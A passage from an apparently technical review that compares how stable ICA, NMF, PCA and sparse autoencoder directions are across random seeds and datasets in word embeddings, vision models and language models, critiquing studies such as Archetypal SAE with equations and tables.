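A linear map fitted to translation pairs was right 85 percent of the time on the separately trained embeddings, so the languages have a lot of structure in common despite PCA's low scores. The principal axes are a poor guide to that structure, perhaps because many of the 300 components have nearly equal variances and can rotate among themselves.

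The random distortion multiplied each table by a matrix $Q$ that rotates and rescales the space. This hardly changed ICA's accuracy, because whitening removes everything in $Q$ except a rotation. ICA searches over all rotations, so the best scores are the same before and after the distortion.

If new text only makes features stronger or weaker, that change is a linear distortion too, which is why it didn't affect ICA's result in the two-feature network. But real changes of text also affect which features occur together and how their strengths are distributed, and no linear distortion can reproduce those effects.

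### Agreement between models is a different question

The comparison of languages uses a different embedding for each language but similar inputs, which are lists of frequent words, many of them translations of one another. This is nearly the opposite of a test for dataset dependence, which would keep the embedding fixed and change the inputs. The agreement is still informative, because a component found in several languages is unlikely to be an accident of one sample. But the comparison doesn't show whether the components would still agree if one list held medical terms and the other held slang.

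Yamagiwa and colleagues also compared five image models on the same 100,000 ImageNet pictures. ICA again gave better-aligned components than PCA, but only the network changed, not the pictures.

In another comparison, they matched fastText with BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence. ICA found 300 pairs of components, and the alignment was again clearer than with PCA. One BERT component responded to "shore" when it meant the edge of the sea but not in the phrase "shore up". Both the model and the inputs changed in this comparison, so either could explain why a component had no match.

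A smaller experiment in the same work does change only the sample. Using a single English embedding, the researchers varied how often each word appeared in the matrix given to ICA. They either included each word once or sampled words in proportion to their frequency raised to a power of ½, ¾ or 1. Powers of ¾ and 1 gave the best results on analogy and similarity tasks when each word kept only a few components. The weighting therefore changed the components enough to affect how useful they were, although the word vectors stayed the same. Yamagiwa and colleagues did not measure how far the directions moved.

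### Running ICA more than once

FastICA, the usual algorithm, starts from a random rotation, so two fits can differ even on the same data. Icasso, a method from brain imaging, measures this by running ICA many times and clustering the components. *Using Independent Component Analysis to detect exoplanet reflection spectrum from composite spectra* (2019) explains that the repeated runs can use either new random starts or resampled data, the two checks that Hyvärinen advised.

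Li, Matsuda and Yanaka (2024), in *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA*, applied Icasso to the fastText embeddings of English, Japanese and Chinese, with ten runs each. They scored each cluster $C$ by

$$I(C)=\text{mean similarity within } C-\text{mean similarity between } C \text{ and all other components}$$

which is close to 1 when every run finds the same component. Of the 300 clusters per language, 118 scored above 0.8 for English, 104 for Chinese and only 64 for Japanese. So between about a fifth and two fifths of the components were highly reproducible, even though the data were the same in every run.

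For comparison, Paulo and Belrose found counterparts for 42 percent of an SAE's latents when the SAE was retrained with a new seed. The two figures are based on different criteria, and agreement across ten runs is harder to reach than agreement between two. Still, although ICA's solution is unique in theory, a practical search evidently does not always return the same components.

Li and colleagues then compared the 118 best clusters from each language and found 47 groups of matching components, 26 of which included all three languages. The groups covered 120 of the 354 components, so about two thirds had no partner. The Japanese set included 54 components below the 0.8 mark, which may have lowered the total. The statistical test also allowed weak matches, since a correlation of about 0.15 was enough to start a group. Five people fluent in all three languages judged whether the grouped components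 had similar meanings, and their agreement with one another was only fair.

The researchers also tried BERT on a collection of translated talks, but ICA did not converge. They attributed this mainly to the small amount of data.

Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance*, applied ICA to newer models that turn a whole sentence into one vector. They fitted 32 components to English sentences and their translations, and identified the component that differed most between a sentence and its translation. They ran ICA from eight random starts for each combination of four models and ten languages, and this component was highly stable in 36 of the 40 combinations. In one of the other four, six runs found one component and two found another, which suggests that ICA could converge to at least two solutions.

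These results concern a single, dominant component, and the other 31 may be less stable. In preliminary tests, Myntti and colleagues found that fits with more components sometimes failed to converge or no longer concentrated the difference between languages in a few components.

When set to return only 32 components, FastICA implementations usually keep the 32 leading principal components and search for rotations only within the space they span. If new text changes that space, ICA can lose a component it would otherwise have found, so a reduced ICA inherits some of PCA's dataset dependence.

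The same study contains most of what a direct test of dataset dependence would need. Its experiments cover 25 models and 29 datasets of questions, translations, summaries and other text, so many of the fits are for the same model on different text. The researchers used these fits to predict benchmark scores and did not compare one model's components across datasets. Sampling noise would be large for the smallest datasets, which have only 80 or 90 pairs of texts, but the translation and question sets have up to 5,000 pairs.

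### Getting ICA to converge on activations

Researchers do not yet seem to have applied Icasso to the intermediate layers of a language model, where even a single ICA fit is difficult. Liu and Han made the most extensive attempt to fit ICA to these layers, using GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, with one million activations per layer from Pile-10k.

Their method starts with whitening. If the centred activations $X$ have covariance $S=U\Lambda U^\top$, with the eigenvectors in $U$ and the eigenvalues in $\Lambda$, the whitened activations are

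$$Z=XU\Lambda^{-1/2}$$

FastICA then improves a unit vector $w$ for each component by repeating the step

$$w\leftarrow \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\tanh(w^\top z_i)-\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-\tanh^2(w^\top z_i)\big)\Big)w$$

After each step it adjusts all the vectors together so that they have length one and lie at right angles. Together they form the rotation $W$. To decide when to stop, the algorithm measures how much each vector turned in the last step:

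$$\mathrm{LIM}_j=1-\big|w_j^{\text{new}}\cdot w_j^{\text{old}}\big|$$

A layer passes the strict test only if all 768 components have values below $10^{-4}$, which means each turns by less than about 0.8°.

Liu and Han made two changes that helped layers pass. They divided each activation by its length, so that a few extremely long activations could not dominate the fit. They also accepted a layer that failed the strict test if 95 percent of its components met the threshold, and marked the remaining components as unstable. The table shows how many of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small passed.

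| Activations used | Strict test, raw | Strict test, normalized | Looser test, raw | Looser test, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million activations, normalization alone raised the number of passing layers from 2 to 8, and the looser test added two more. For layers that still failed, Liu and Han halved the number of components and tried again.

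Passing the test does not show that the components are correct. Nine layers passed with only 1,000 normalized activations, barely more than the 768 dimensions. In such a small sample, ICA can find a direction along which one activation lies far from all the others. That direction is extremely non-Gaussian for reasons unrelated to the network, so a fit can converge to a pattern that another sample would not contain. Yamagiwa and colleagues discuss this risk for their own data and consider it slight because they had 50,000 words for 300 dimensions.

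Normalization also changes the distribution of activations that ICA fits, so components from raw and normalized activations may differ even when both fits converge. A comparison of corpora therefore requires the same preprocessing for each corpus.

### When an unfinished search looks like a change of dataset

If ICA stops before it converges, its components depend partly on the starting point. Two fits to different corpora will then differ even if the best components are identical. A comparison that ignores this would attribute all of the difference to the dataset.

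Repeating the fit on the same corpus removes much of the problem, but not all of it if one corpus is harder to fit. Suppose two corpora have the same best components, and that settled components match with a cosine of 1 and unsettled ones with a cosine of 0.3. On corpus A, 20 percent of components fail to settle, and those same components and another 20 percent fail on corpus B. The average matched cosine is then 0.86 between two fits to A, 0.72 between two fits to B, and 0.72 between a fit to A and a fit to B. The two within-corpus values average 0.79, which is 0.07 higher than the value between corpora, so the corpora appear to differ even though their best components are the same.

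Liu and Han mark unstable components, so a comparison could exclude those components, which would partly solve the problem. Reporting how many components converged on each corpus would also help.

Unequal amounts of data can also confuse comparisons between methods. When Cunningham and colleagues compared ICA with SAEs, they fitted ICA to only about 4 million residual-stream activations because it converged slowly, while PCA received as much data as the SAEs. In a study of dataset dependence, the same imbalance would give ICA more sampling noise than the other methods.

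*ICA Lens for openai-community/gpt2* describes a later release with all 768 components for each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. The components were computed from about 5.5 million Pile-10k activations with 20 iterations per layer, but the description includes no measure of convergence. Comparing them with the earlier components would give some idea of how much they change with more data from the same corpus, but would not isolate sampling noise, because the number of iterations also changed.

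### Readable components from one corpus

Liu and Han tested whether people could interpret the components. They drew 50 converged components at random from each of the three models, and annotators studied the text on which each component scored highest. The annotators labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium and 7 with low, and found the other 8 unclear. A second annotator wrote new test sentences for the 127 confident labels and found full support for 121 and partial support for the other 6.

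The labels make it unlikely that most components are artefacts of a tiny sample, but they do not show that another corpus would yield the same components. Liu and Han fitted the components for every residual-stream layer on Pile-10k alone, so a component can have an accurate label and still be in the dictionary because of that corpus.

Judging by their labels, some components might depend more on the corpus than others. Some respond to words such as "after", "very" and "with", which occur in almost any English text. Others respond to clinical study protocols, parts in mechanical patents, legal citations or code for translating software. These subjects are common in the Pile but would be rare in a collection of everyday conversations.

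Liu and Han's measure of context also supports this. For each component, they found how many preceding tokens the model needs before the component becomes active. Components with heavier-tailed scores tended to need less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. ICA favors components with heavy-tailed scores, so it may find components for particular words more reliably than components for broad subjects. If so, ICA could look stable across corpora mainly because many of its components track common words.

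The paper proposes refitting ICA on different datasets to find directions specific to a task or a type of text, since each fit takes little compute. This proposal seems to assume that some components change with the corpus, but it doesn't measure that change. The same refits would also show how many components persist across datasets.

They also compared each ICA component with its nearest direction in a public SAE for the same layer. Most overlaps were moderate. Among the sampled components, the median cosine was about 0.43 in each model, and values ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. For GPT-2 Small, the best match among 30,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.15, so the typical overlap is well above chance, but it is well below the 0.7 threshold that several SAE studies use to count two latents as the same.

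Part of the disagreement between ICA and the SAEs in this comparison could come from the text rather than the method. Other groups trained the SAEs on different text and far larger samples, with 4 to 16 billion training tokens for each SAE in Gemma Scope. Fitting both methods to the same two corpora would show how much of the disagreement comes from the text.

### Why ICA is only a partial control for sparsity

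ICA has no sparsity penalty, but its usual contrast function still favours sparse scores. FastICA maximises the squared difference between the average of $\log\cosh u$ over the scores and its value for a Gaussian, which is 0.375.

A score that is zero on 95 percent of tokens and either 4.47 or −4.47, equally often, on the rest has a variance of one. Its average log cosh is 0.19, far below the Gaussian value. A score that is always 1 or −1, equally often, has the same variance but is as far from sparse as possible. Its average log cosh is 0.43, slightly above the Gaussian value. FastICA's objective is higher for both scores than for a Gaussian one, but it is about ten times as large for the sparse score as for the other.

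Excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian and rises as the tails become heavier, shows the same link. If a score is zero except on a share $p$ of tokens, where it takes either of two opposite values equally often, its excess kurtosis is

$$\kappa=\frac1p-3$$

The median independent component of the English fastText embedding had a kurtosis of 30, which would correspond to activity on about 3 percent of words. For Chinese, the median kurtosis was 12, which would correspond to about 7 percent. These percentages are only a guide, because scores on most words are small rather than exactly zero.

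Yamagiwa and colleagues tested analogies between countries and their capitals, keeping only the ten largest components of each word. Accuracy was 90 percent with ICA and 37 percent with PCA. With all 300 components, both reached 97 percent. ICA thus produced a nearly sparse description of each word without a sparsity penalty.

SAE directions have heavy tails too. Liu and Han projected the activations of each model onto random directions, SAE decoder directions and ICA directions. The random projections were nearly Gaussian, the SAE projections had clearly higher kurtosis, and the ICA projections had the highest. The test slightly favours ICA because it used the vectors from which ICA computes its scores, but used the SAE's decoder vectors instead of the encoder vectors from which the SAE computes its scores. Even so, the results show that both methods tend to find directions along which a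 few activations lie far from the rest.

ICA components and SAE latents differ in how sparse they are. On a sentence about a visit to a bank, SAE latents mostly peaked at a single word or a short phrase, while several ICA components stayed active across related words such as "deposit", "check" and "cash". ICA also gives every token a score on every component, whereas an SAE sets most of its latents to exactly zero. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (2022) points out that ICA always returns as many components as the user requests, so if the data contain fewer independent sources, some components will hold only noise. Those components would probably change with the sample, whether or not sparsity affects dataset dependence.

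If ICA components and SAE latents both changed a great deal between corpora, the cause could be their shared preference for heavy-tailed scores, or it could be the fitting of any basis to data. A comparison with PCA would be needed to distinguish these explanations. If well-converged ICA components stayed the same while SAE latents changed, that preference could not fully explain the change. The SAE's explicit sparsity penalty or its much larger dictionary would then be more likely causes.

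## Nonnegative factors of vision model activations

NMF is the only older method whose stability has been compared with that of SAEs on the same activations and with dictionaries of the same size. Fel and colleagues made the comparison in *Archetypal SAE*, where they set out to show that SAEs are unstable and to offer a remedy. Two forms of NMF returned nearly the same directions in every run, while ordinary SAEs did not. This suggests that the instability comes from SAEs rather than from fitting directions in general. But the runs used different random seeds on the same dataset, and a later study gives reason to doubt part of the result.

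### Agreement between runs on DINOv2

Fel and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 2,000 directions to DINOv2's 768-dimensional patch activations. They compared semi-NMF and convex NMF with three ordinary SAEs: a vanilla SAE with an $\ell_1$ penalty, a TopK SAE, and a JumpReLU SAE, which sets an amount to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. They also tested their own design, the relaxed archetypal SAE, which keeps each direction close to an average of real activations. To measure stability, they ran each method four times on the same data with different seeds and computed the matched cosine.

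| Method | Matched cosine between runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3% |
| Vanilla SAE | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9% |

As a first approximation, they interpret a score near 0.5 to mean that half the concepts return in a new run and the other half are new. An average can't establish this, because it would also be near 0.5 if every direction had a match with a cosine of about 0.5. In their own illustration, the second most important concept for rabbits in one TopK run has only a partial match in another run, with a cosine of 0.58.

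The $\ell_1$ penalty added to NMF left about 90 percent of the amounts at zero, the same share as in the SAEs, so the result can't show that removing sparsity makes a dictionary stable. It does suggest that sparsity and an overcomplete dictionary are not enough to make one unstable, because methods with the same sparsity and number of directions scored from 0.54 to 0.93.

Other researchers who apply NMF to activations often add sparsity too. *A Concept-Based Explainability Framework for Large Multimodal Models* (2024) uses semi-NMF with an $\ell_1$ penalty, in the expectation that any one sample contains only a few concepts. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), systematic large-scale comparisons of semi-NMF with SAEs are still limited.

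The NMF variants also left more of the variance in the activations unexplained: 33 and 45 percent, compared with 10 to 16 percent for the SAEs. A method that captures only the strongest patterns may be stable because those patterns are easy for any method to find again.

SAEs for vision-language models provide some support for this. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* (2025) compares five SAEs, each with 4,096 concepts, trained from different seeds on the same SigLIP2 activations. Their average similarity was only 0.16, but the concepts with the highest energy, roughly those active most strongly and most often, matched almost perfectly. If the same is true of DINOv2, semi-NMF should be compared with only the strongest SAE latents, using just enough of them to explain 67 percent of the variance. The SAE might then look about as stable as semi-NMF.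 In GPT-2, however, Delisle and Tan found that the most important latents were the least stable until they removed the first principal component.

Stable directions are not necessarily the right ones. Convex NMF had the highest stability on ImageNet but the lowest accuracy in a test on images with known objects. For this test, Fel and colleagues made 12 sets of collages. Each collage combined four objects from a pool of 9 to 20, and they fitted as many directions as there were objects in the pool. They measured how accurately the best single direction predicted whether an object was present. With DINOv2, convex NMF scored 0.76, semi-NMF 0.83, ICA 0.81, PCA 0.80 and the ordinary SAEs 0.80 to 0.81. Always answering "absent" would score between 0.56 and 0.80, depending on the number of objects in the pool, so none of these methods did very well.

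### Runs that start from the same directions

The archetypal SAE seems to show that an SAE can be as stable as NMF without losing accuracy. Its dictionary is

$$D=WC+\Lambda$$

where the rows of $C$ are 32,000 reference points, each row of $W$ holds nonnegative weights that sum to one, and $\Lambda$ allows a small departure from the resulting averages. The reference points come from K-means, an algorithm that sorts activations into clusters and represents each cluster by its average, or centroid. Without $\Lambda$, the directions obey the same constraint as convex NMF factors. Fel and colleagues attribute the stability of the archetypal SAE to this anchoring in the data.

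Their own figures give reason to doubt this explanation, because they show that factors need not be close to the data to get a high stability score. Semi-NMF was almost exactly as stable as convex NMF, although its factors were about as far from real activations as the vanilla SAE's directions were. The average cosine distance from a direction to the nearest activation was 0.43 for semi-NMF, 0.45 for the vanilla SAE and 0.09 for convex NMF.

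They also prove a bound on how much the dictionary can change between two datasets $A$ and $A'$ whose difference has a norm of at most $\varepsilon$. For the version without $\Lambda$,

$$\|D-D'\|_F\le\sqrt k\,\varepsilon+2\sqrt k\,\min\big(\|A\|_F,\|A'\|_F\big)$$

The second term remains even if the datasets are identical, so the bound doesn't imply that similar data give similar dictionaries. The bound is also extremely loose. For 250 million activations of length one, it would allow each direction to move by about 31,600, although two averages of such activations are at most 2 apart.

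In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found a simpler explanation for the stability. The archetypal SAE starts with $W$ as an identity matrix and $\Lambda$ at zero, so its first directions are the K-means centroids themselves. The runs used the same centroids, so their dictionaries were identical before training, unlike those of the ordinary SAEs. Only the encoder weights and the order of the data differed between the archetypal runs.

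Brzozowski and Chung therefore distinguish stability from stabilization. Two runs are stable if their dictionaries agree at the end of training. They stabilize if their dictionaries start out different and grow more alike during training. Only stabilization is evidence that the data lead different runs to the same directions, because runs that start from the same dictionary can agree for that reason alone.

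To test for stabilization, they trained pairs of SAEs with 4,096 latents on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M and measured the average cosine distance from each direction to its nearest neighbour in the other run. For archetypal SAEs with the usual shared start, the distance stayed near zero throughout. When the archetypal runs started from different random averages of the centroids, it fell from 0.88 to about 0.35. For ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts, it fell to about 0.17. The runs with the archetypal constraint therefore converged, but more slowly than those without it.

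They then separated the effect of the constraint from that of the starting point. The next table gives the distance between two runs (one minus the matched cosine) and the share of variance explained. The vision data are DINOv2 activations for images of rabbits, and the language data are Pythia-160M activations for Wikipedia text.

| SAE | Vision: distance | Vision: variance explained | Language: distance | Language: variance explained |
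|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, K-means start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| Archetypal with the constraint removed, K-means start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |
| TopK, K-means start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The last two rows count as one result because an archetypal SAE without its constraint is a TopK SAE written in a different way. Giving the TopK SAE a shared K-means start reduced the distance by 84 percent for vision and 44 percent for language, with little loss of reconstruction. Adding the constraint to the same start made the runs less alike, so the archetypal SAE's advantage in this experiment comes from the shared start.

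The experiment covers one class of images and one layer of one language model, with a single group of settings. Its two tests also gave different results for archetypal runs on Pythia that shared a start. The distance between these runs stayed near zero in the first test but ended at 0.170 in the second. Part of the difference could come from the measure, because the first test used nearest neighbours and the second used one-to-one pairs.

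A low score for agreement between SAE seeds may reflect the choice of starting point more than the sparsity of the solution. On DINOv2, the TopK SAE with a random start had a matched cosine of 0.57 on the rabbit images, close to the 0.54 that Fel and colleagues found on all of ImageNet. The same SAE, with the same limit on active latents, reached 0.93 from a shared start.

### Does the objection apply to NMF?

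Brzozowski and Chung did not test NMF, so applying their criticism to it is an inference. NMF runs could plausibly share a starting point, because K-means is a standard way to initialize semi-NMF. *CPG-PAD* (2026), a study of systems that detect faked faces, always starts semi-NMF from the same K-means solution and notes that new seeds add no variation. Its average cosine of 0.844 across all 15 concepts measures how they respond to a change in a setting other than the seed. If the NMF variants in *Archetypal SAE* began in the same way, their scores of 0.925 and 0.933 are weak evidence on whether different starts lead to the same factors.

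NMF still gives fairly similar results when it starts from different points. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports five NMF fits, differing only in initialization, for each of a large set of vision models. The median agreement over 8,100 factors, measured by squared cosine and corrected for chance, was 0.84. Half of the factors scored between 0.75 and 0.90, but the full range was 0.23 to 0.995. Shared starts therefore do not fully explain NMF's stability, although some factors depend heavily on the seed, as expected of a method that can have several equally good solutions.

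Researchers also disagree on how to classify the methods. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) lists PCA and the archetypal SAE as stable, meaning that they give similar results when run again, and semi-NMF and the vanilla SAE as unstable. PCA meets this definition automatically, and the archetypal SAE may meet it only because its runs start at the same point.

### Cosines between vectors with a shared mean

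Brzozowski and Chung's second objection is that a shared mean can make K-means centroids look more similar than they are. Activations often have a large average vector, and all the centroids computed from them contain it. This raises the cosine between centroids even if they represent very different things. The average cosine between two centroids was 0.298 for DINOv2 and 0.362 for Pythia-160M. Subtracting the mean from the activations reduced both averages to almost exactly zero.

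*Archetypal SAE* reports standardizing every entry of the activations, which would have removed the mean. Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library, so it is unclear whether the published scores for DINOv2 contain the distortion.

Its possible size is easier to estimate. Suppose that every direction has length one and contains the same shared vector, which makes up a fraction $\rho$ of its squared length. If the remaining parts of two directions have cosine $c$, the cosine between the full directions is

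$$\rho+(1-\rho)\,c$$

With $\rho=0.3$, two directions whose remaining parts are unrelated have a cosine of 0.3, while a pair with $c=0.9$ rises only to 0.93. The distortion therefore raises the cosine of poor matches much more than that of good ones.

For NMF, the stable ranks that Fel and colleagues report help to limit $\rho$. A dictionary's stable rank is the sum of its directions' squared lengths divided by the square of its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$. It is low when one direction accounts for much of the dictionary. The stable rank was 142 for TopK, but only 5.4 for semi-NMF and 6.7 for convex NMF. Both NMF dictionaries also contained at least one pair of directions with a cosine of 0.999. These figures might suggest that all the factors are nearly parallel, in which case any two runs would match well.

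The stable rank itself rules this out if the factors have equal length. For $k$ directions of length one, the average cosine over all pairs satisfies

$$\bar c=\frac1{k^2}\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^{k}d_i\Big\|^2\ \le\ \frac{\sigma_1^2}{k}=\frac{1}{\text{stable rank}}$$

The average cosine between two factors can therefore be at most 0.19 for semi-NMF and 0.15 for convex NMF. The factors have more in common than the directions of the TopK SAE, whose average can't exceed 0.007, but most of them are far from parallel. (If their lengths varied when the rank was computed, a few long factors could have lowered it, and the bound would not hold.)

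Even if the common part of the semi-NMF factors has its largest possible size, $\rho=0.19$, their remaining parts must have a cosine of about 0.91 to produce the reported 0.925. The effective rank of semi-NMF, a second estimate of how many dimensions a dictionary uses, was 186. Among 2,000 random directions in 186 dimensions, the closest one to a given direction has a cosine of about 0.25 with it. With the common part added, unrelated factors would therefore have a cosine of only about 0.4. So the shared mean could explain some of the agreement between NMF runs, but not most of it.

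The pair with a cosine of 0.999 shows that the dictionary contains at least one near-duplicate. If it contains hundreds, the 2,000 factors represent far fewer distinct concepts, and the high score applies to a smaller dictionary than it seems to. Counting the factors that have a close neighbour in their own dictionary would show how many near-duplicates there are. A shared starting point is a more serious possible flaw in the NMF scores than a shared mean.

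### Changing the images

All of these scores come from repeated runs on the same data. Fel and colleagues also saw "a similar trend" after altering 5 or 10 percent of the dataset, but two such datasets still share at least 90 percent of their content. If a method scores about the same with and without the alteration, changing the data added almost nothing to the effect of the seed. This change is too small to show how NMF or SAEs would respond to a new kind of image.

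In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) applied PCA, NMF and K-means to activations from the last layer of three image classifiers. For one ImageNet class at a time, they fitted each method to different subsets of 1,000 images and matched the resulting directions by cosine similarity. The table gives averages over ten classes. Lower stability scores mean more similar directions, so the scores are presumably cosine distances.

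| Method | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | Share of amounts equal to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0% |
| NMF | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 44–68% |
| K-means | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 95% |

K-means, which describes each activation by a single centroid, was the most stable method, and PCA, which uses every component for every activation, was the least stable. We would expect the opposite ranking if sparsity made directions unstable. NMF set about half of its coefficients to zero, although it had no sparsity penalty in this study.

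PCA probably did poorly because the gaps between some of its eigenvalues are small. The K-means amounts were 95 percent zero, which implies 20 directions per class, and the later components among 20 probably have similar variances. With only 1,000 images in a subset, these components could rotate among themselves, which matched cosine counts as instability. PCA would also score badly if the matching treated a component and its negative as different directions, but whether it did is unclear from the description of the measure.

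The cosine also favours NMF because NMF factors have no negative entries, so even unrelated factors point in somewhat similar directions. If the entries were independent and followed an exponential distribution, two unrelated factors would have a cosine of about 0.5, compared with about zero for two unrelated principal components. NMF's distance of 0.16 would then be about a third of the distance between unrelated factors, and PCA's 0.41 would be about two fifths of the distance between unrelated components. NMF would still be ahead, but by much less than in the raw scores.

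More importantly, the subsets came from the same class, so the 2023 scores measure sampling noise rather than dataset dependence. The scores also don't cover SAEs. Comparing rabbit images with car images would have tested a real change of dataset, but the directions would have differed partly because each class contains things the other lacks.

The number of factors also matters. *Nonnegative matrix factorization and the principle of the common cause* (2025) fits NMF to the pixels of two separate halves of a collection of face photographs, with noise added to one half and the same seed for both. The two sets of factors agreed when the number of factors was small, but the agreement gradually disappeared as the number rose to 72. The experiment used pixels rather than activations, and the noise is a further difference between the halves. Even so, the result is a reason not to compare 20 NMF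 factors with thousands of SAE latents.

The nearest evidence on a larger change of data comes from SAEs. *Interpreting the linear structure of vision-language model embedding spaces* also describes SAEs trained on different mixtures of image and text activations. The highest-energy concepts remained stable across all the mixtures, as they had across seeds. This suggests that the strongest SAE directions depend little on the dataset, at least in that model. The same experiment with NMF would show whether its factors are any more robust than these directions.

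Convex NMF may depend more on its dataset than the agreement between runs with different seeds suggests. Its factors are averages of activations, so new images change the set of possible factors, even if the network represents both sets of images with the same features. In an archetypal SAE, new images would also change the centroids, and therefore the starting point. The design that makes runs agree on one dataset could therefore make dictionaries from two datasets less alike.

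### Semi-NMF in language models

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) applied semi-NMF to the MLP layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. An MLP layer processes each token separately through a large set of neurons, and each factor is a weighted group of those neurons. They computed 100 to 400 factors from only 200 sentences, which GPT-4o-mini had written about 20 concepts.

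During fitting, Shafran and colleagues kept only the largest 1 percent of the entries in each factor, or 5 percent for GPT-2, so that each factor would involve few neurons. They did not penalize the number of factors active for a token. An SAE instead limits the number of active directions but usually lets each direction use every dimension. Comparing the two methods could help show which kind of sparsity matters, but Shafran and colleagues did not measure stability directly.

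They compared starting the fit from random numbers, from K-means and from a singular value decomposition. The factors detected concepts about equally well in each case. In the first layer of Llama, for instance, the average scores were 2.99, 2.55 and 2.76, with standard deviations of at least 1.5. Starting from K-means, the fit reached a solution in about 1,500 steps on average, less than half as many as from a random start. The factors themselves may still have differed, since two quite different sets of neuron groups could detect concepts equally well.

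For the detection test, GPT-4o-mini described each factor from the text that activated it most, then wrote five new sentences that expressed the description and five that did not. More than three quarters of the factors responded more strongly to the first five. They also did better than SAEs with 100 latents trained on the same 200 sentences, but the SAEs proved hard to train on so little text. The factors evidently capture more than the exact wording of the original sentences. But the new sentences concerned the same concepts, so we can't tell from this test whether semi-NMF would find the same factors in a different dataset.

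Shafran and colleagues also fitted semi-NMF to two other collections. A set of 200 sentences about units of time gave factors for individual weekdays and the weekend. A set of 873 sentences built around 50 random nouns gave factors related to dining, music and other subjects. This contrast is weak evidence of dataset dependence, because the two collections cover different subjects. Comparing factors for things that occur in both, such as common verbs or punctuation, would be more informative. The researchers counted how many of their strongest neurons the weekday factors had in common, and the same count could compare factors from two datasets if both came from the same layer of the same model.

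## Controls with unfitted directions and untrained networks

The semi-NMF factors for weekdays and for dining differ in their labels, which come from reading the text on which each direction scores highest. The dataset therefore affects both which direction a method fits and how someone labels it. A control with fixed directions shows how much labels can change when only the text changes. A second control keeps the text but uses an untrained network, to show how much of a dictionary could come from the text itself.

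### Neurons and random directions in BERT

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences through BERT in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. The sentences came from Quora questions, Wikipedia passages in a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they kept the 768-entry final-layer activation vector of the special token that BERT puts at the start.

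They then examined single neurons, which are the coordinate axes of this space, and random directions. Neither kind of direction was fitted to any of the four datasets. For a direction $d$ and a dataset $P$, they looked at

$$T_P(d)=\text{the ten sentences in } P \text{ with the largest } d^\top a$$

Neuron 221 of the same network had different top sentences in each dataset. On Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering passages, they described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described someone taking out an object, such as a business card or a walkie-talkie.

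To find out how common this is, two annotators judged whether each set of ten sentences had a pattern. They knew which dataset the sentences came from, but not whether the set was top-scoring or random.

| Ten sentences shown | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
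| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions looked as meaningful as neurons. The patterns also changed with the dataset, and Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. This average is probably based on few neurons, because each dataset had only five to eight of the 25 neuron sets. There is also no baseline for how many patterns a neuron would show in several samples of the same dataset.

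Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. First, the datasets occupy different regions of activation space, so the sentences farthest along a direction come from a different region in each dataset. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's dataset with high accuracy. Second, BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to be neighbours with something in common. In support of this, when a set of top sentences had a pattern, its sentences were more often about as similar to one another as near neighbours are. Third, some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others.

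Unusual sentences also contribute to the effect. The most isolated 1 percent of Quora sentences made up 48 percent of the top-ten places, but the effect persisted without them.

Some meaning did carry over between datasets. The researchers divided the sentences into fifths by their score on a neuron and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. In any one dataset, this was true of 23 to 30 percent of neuron–word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. It was true in all four datasets for only 1.9 percent of pairs, but this was nearly four times the 0.5 percent expected if the results in the four datasets were unrelated.

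### Changed labels and changed directions

In the two-feature network, a direction's label can change while the direction stays fixed. A direction at 30°, halfway between the question feature and the code feature, has the score $0.87(s_q+s_c)$, so it responds equally to both. In dataset A, the question feature supplies 80 percent of the variance in this score, and most of the highest-scoring tokens would concern questions. In dataset B, the code feature supplies 80 percent, and the same direction would probably get a label about code.

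This mistake can't happen with matched cosine, which compares the vectors and ignores their labels. In the GPT-2 experiment, SAEs trained on different text shared far fewer latents than SAEs with different seeds. That result is therefore evidence about directions, as is the difficulty of reconstructing the refusal direction from a few of the Pile SAE's latents. Variance explained is less direct evidence, because it also depends on the encoder.

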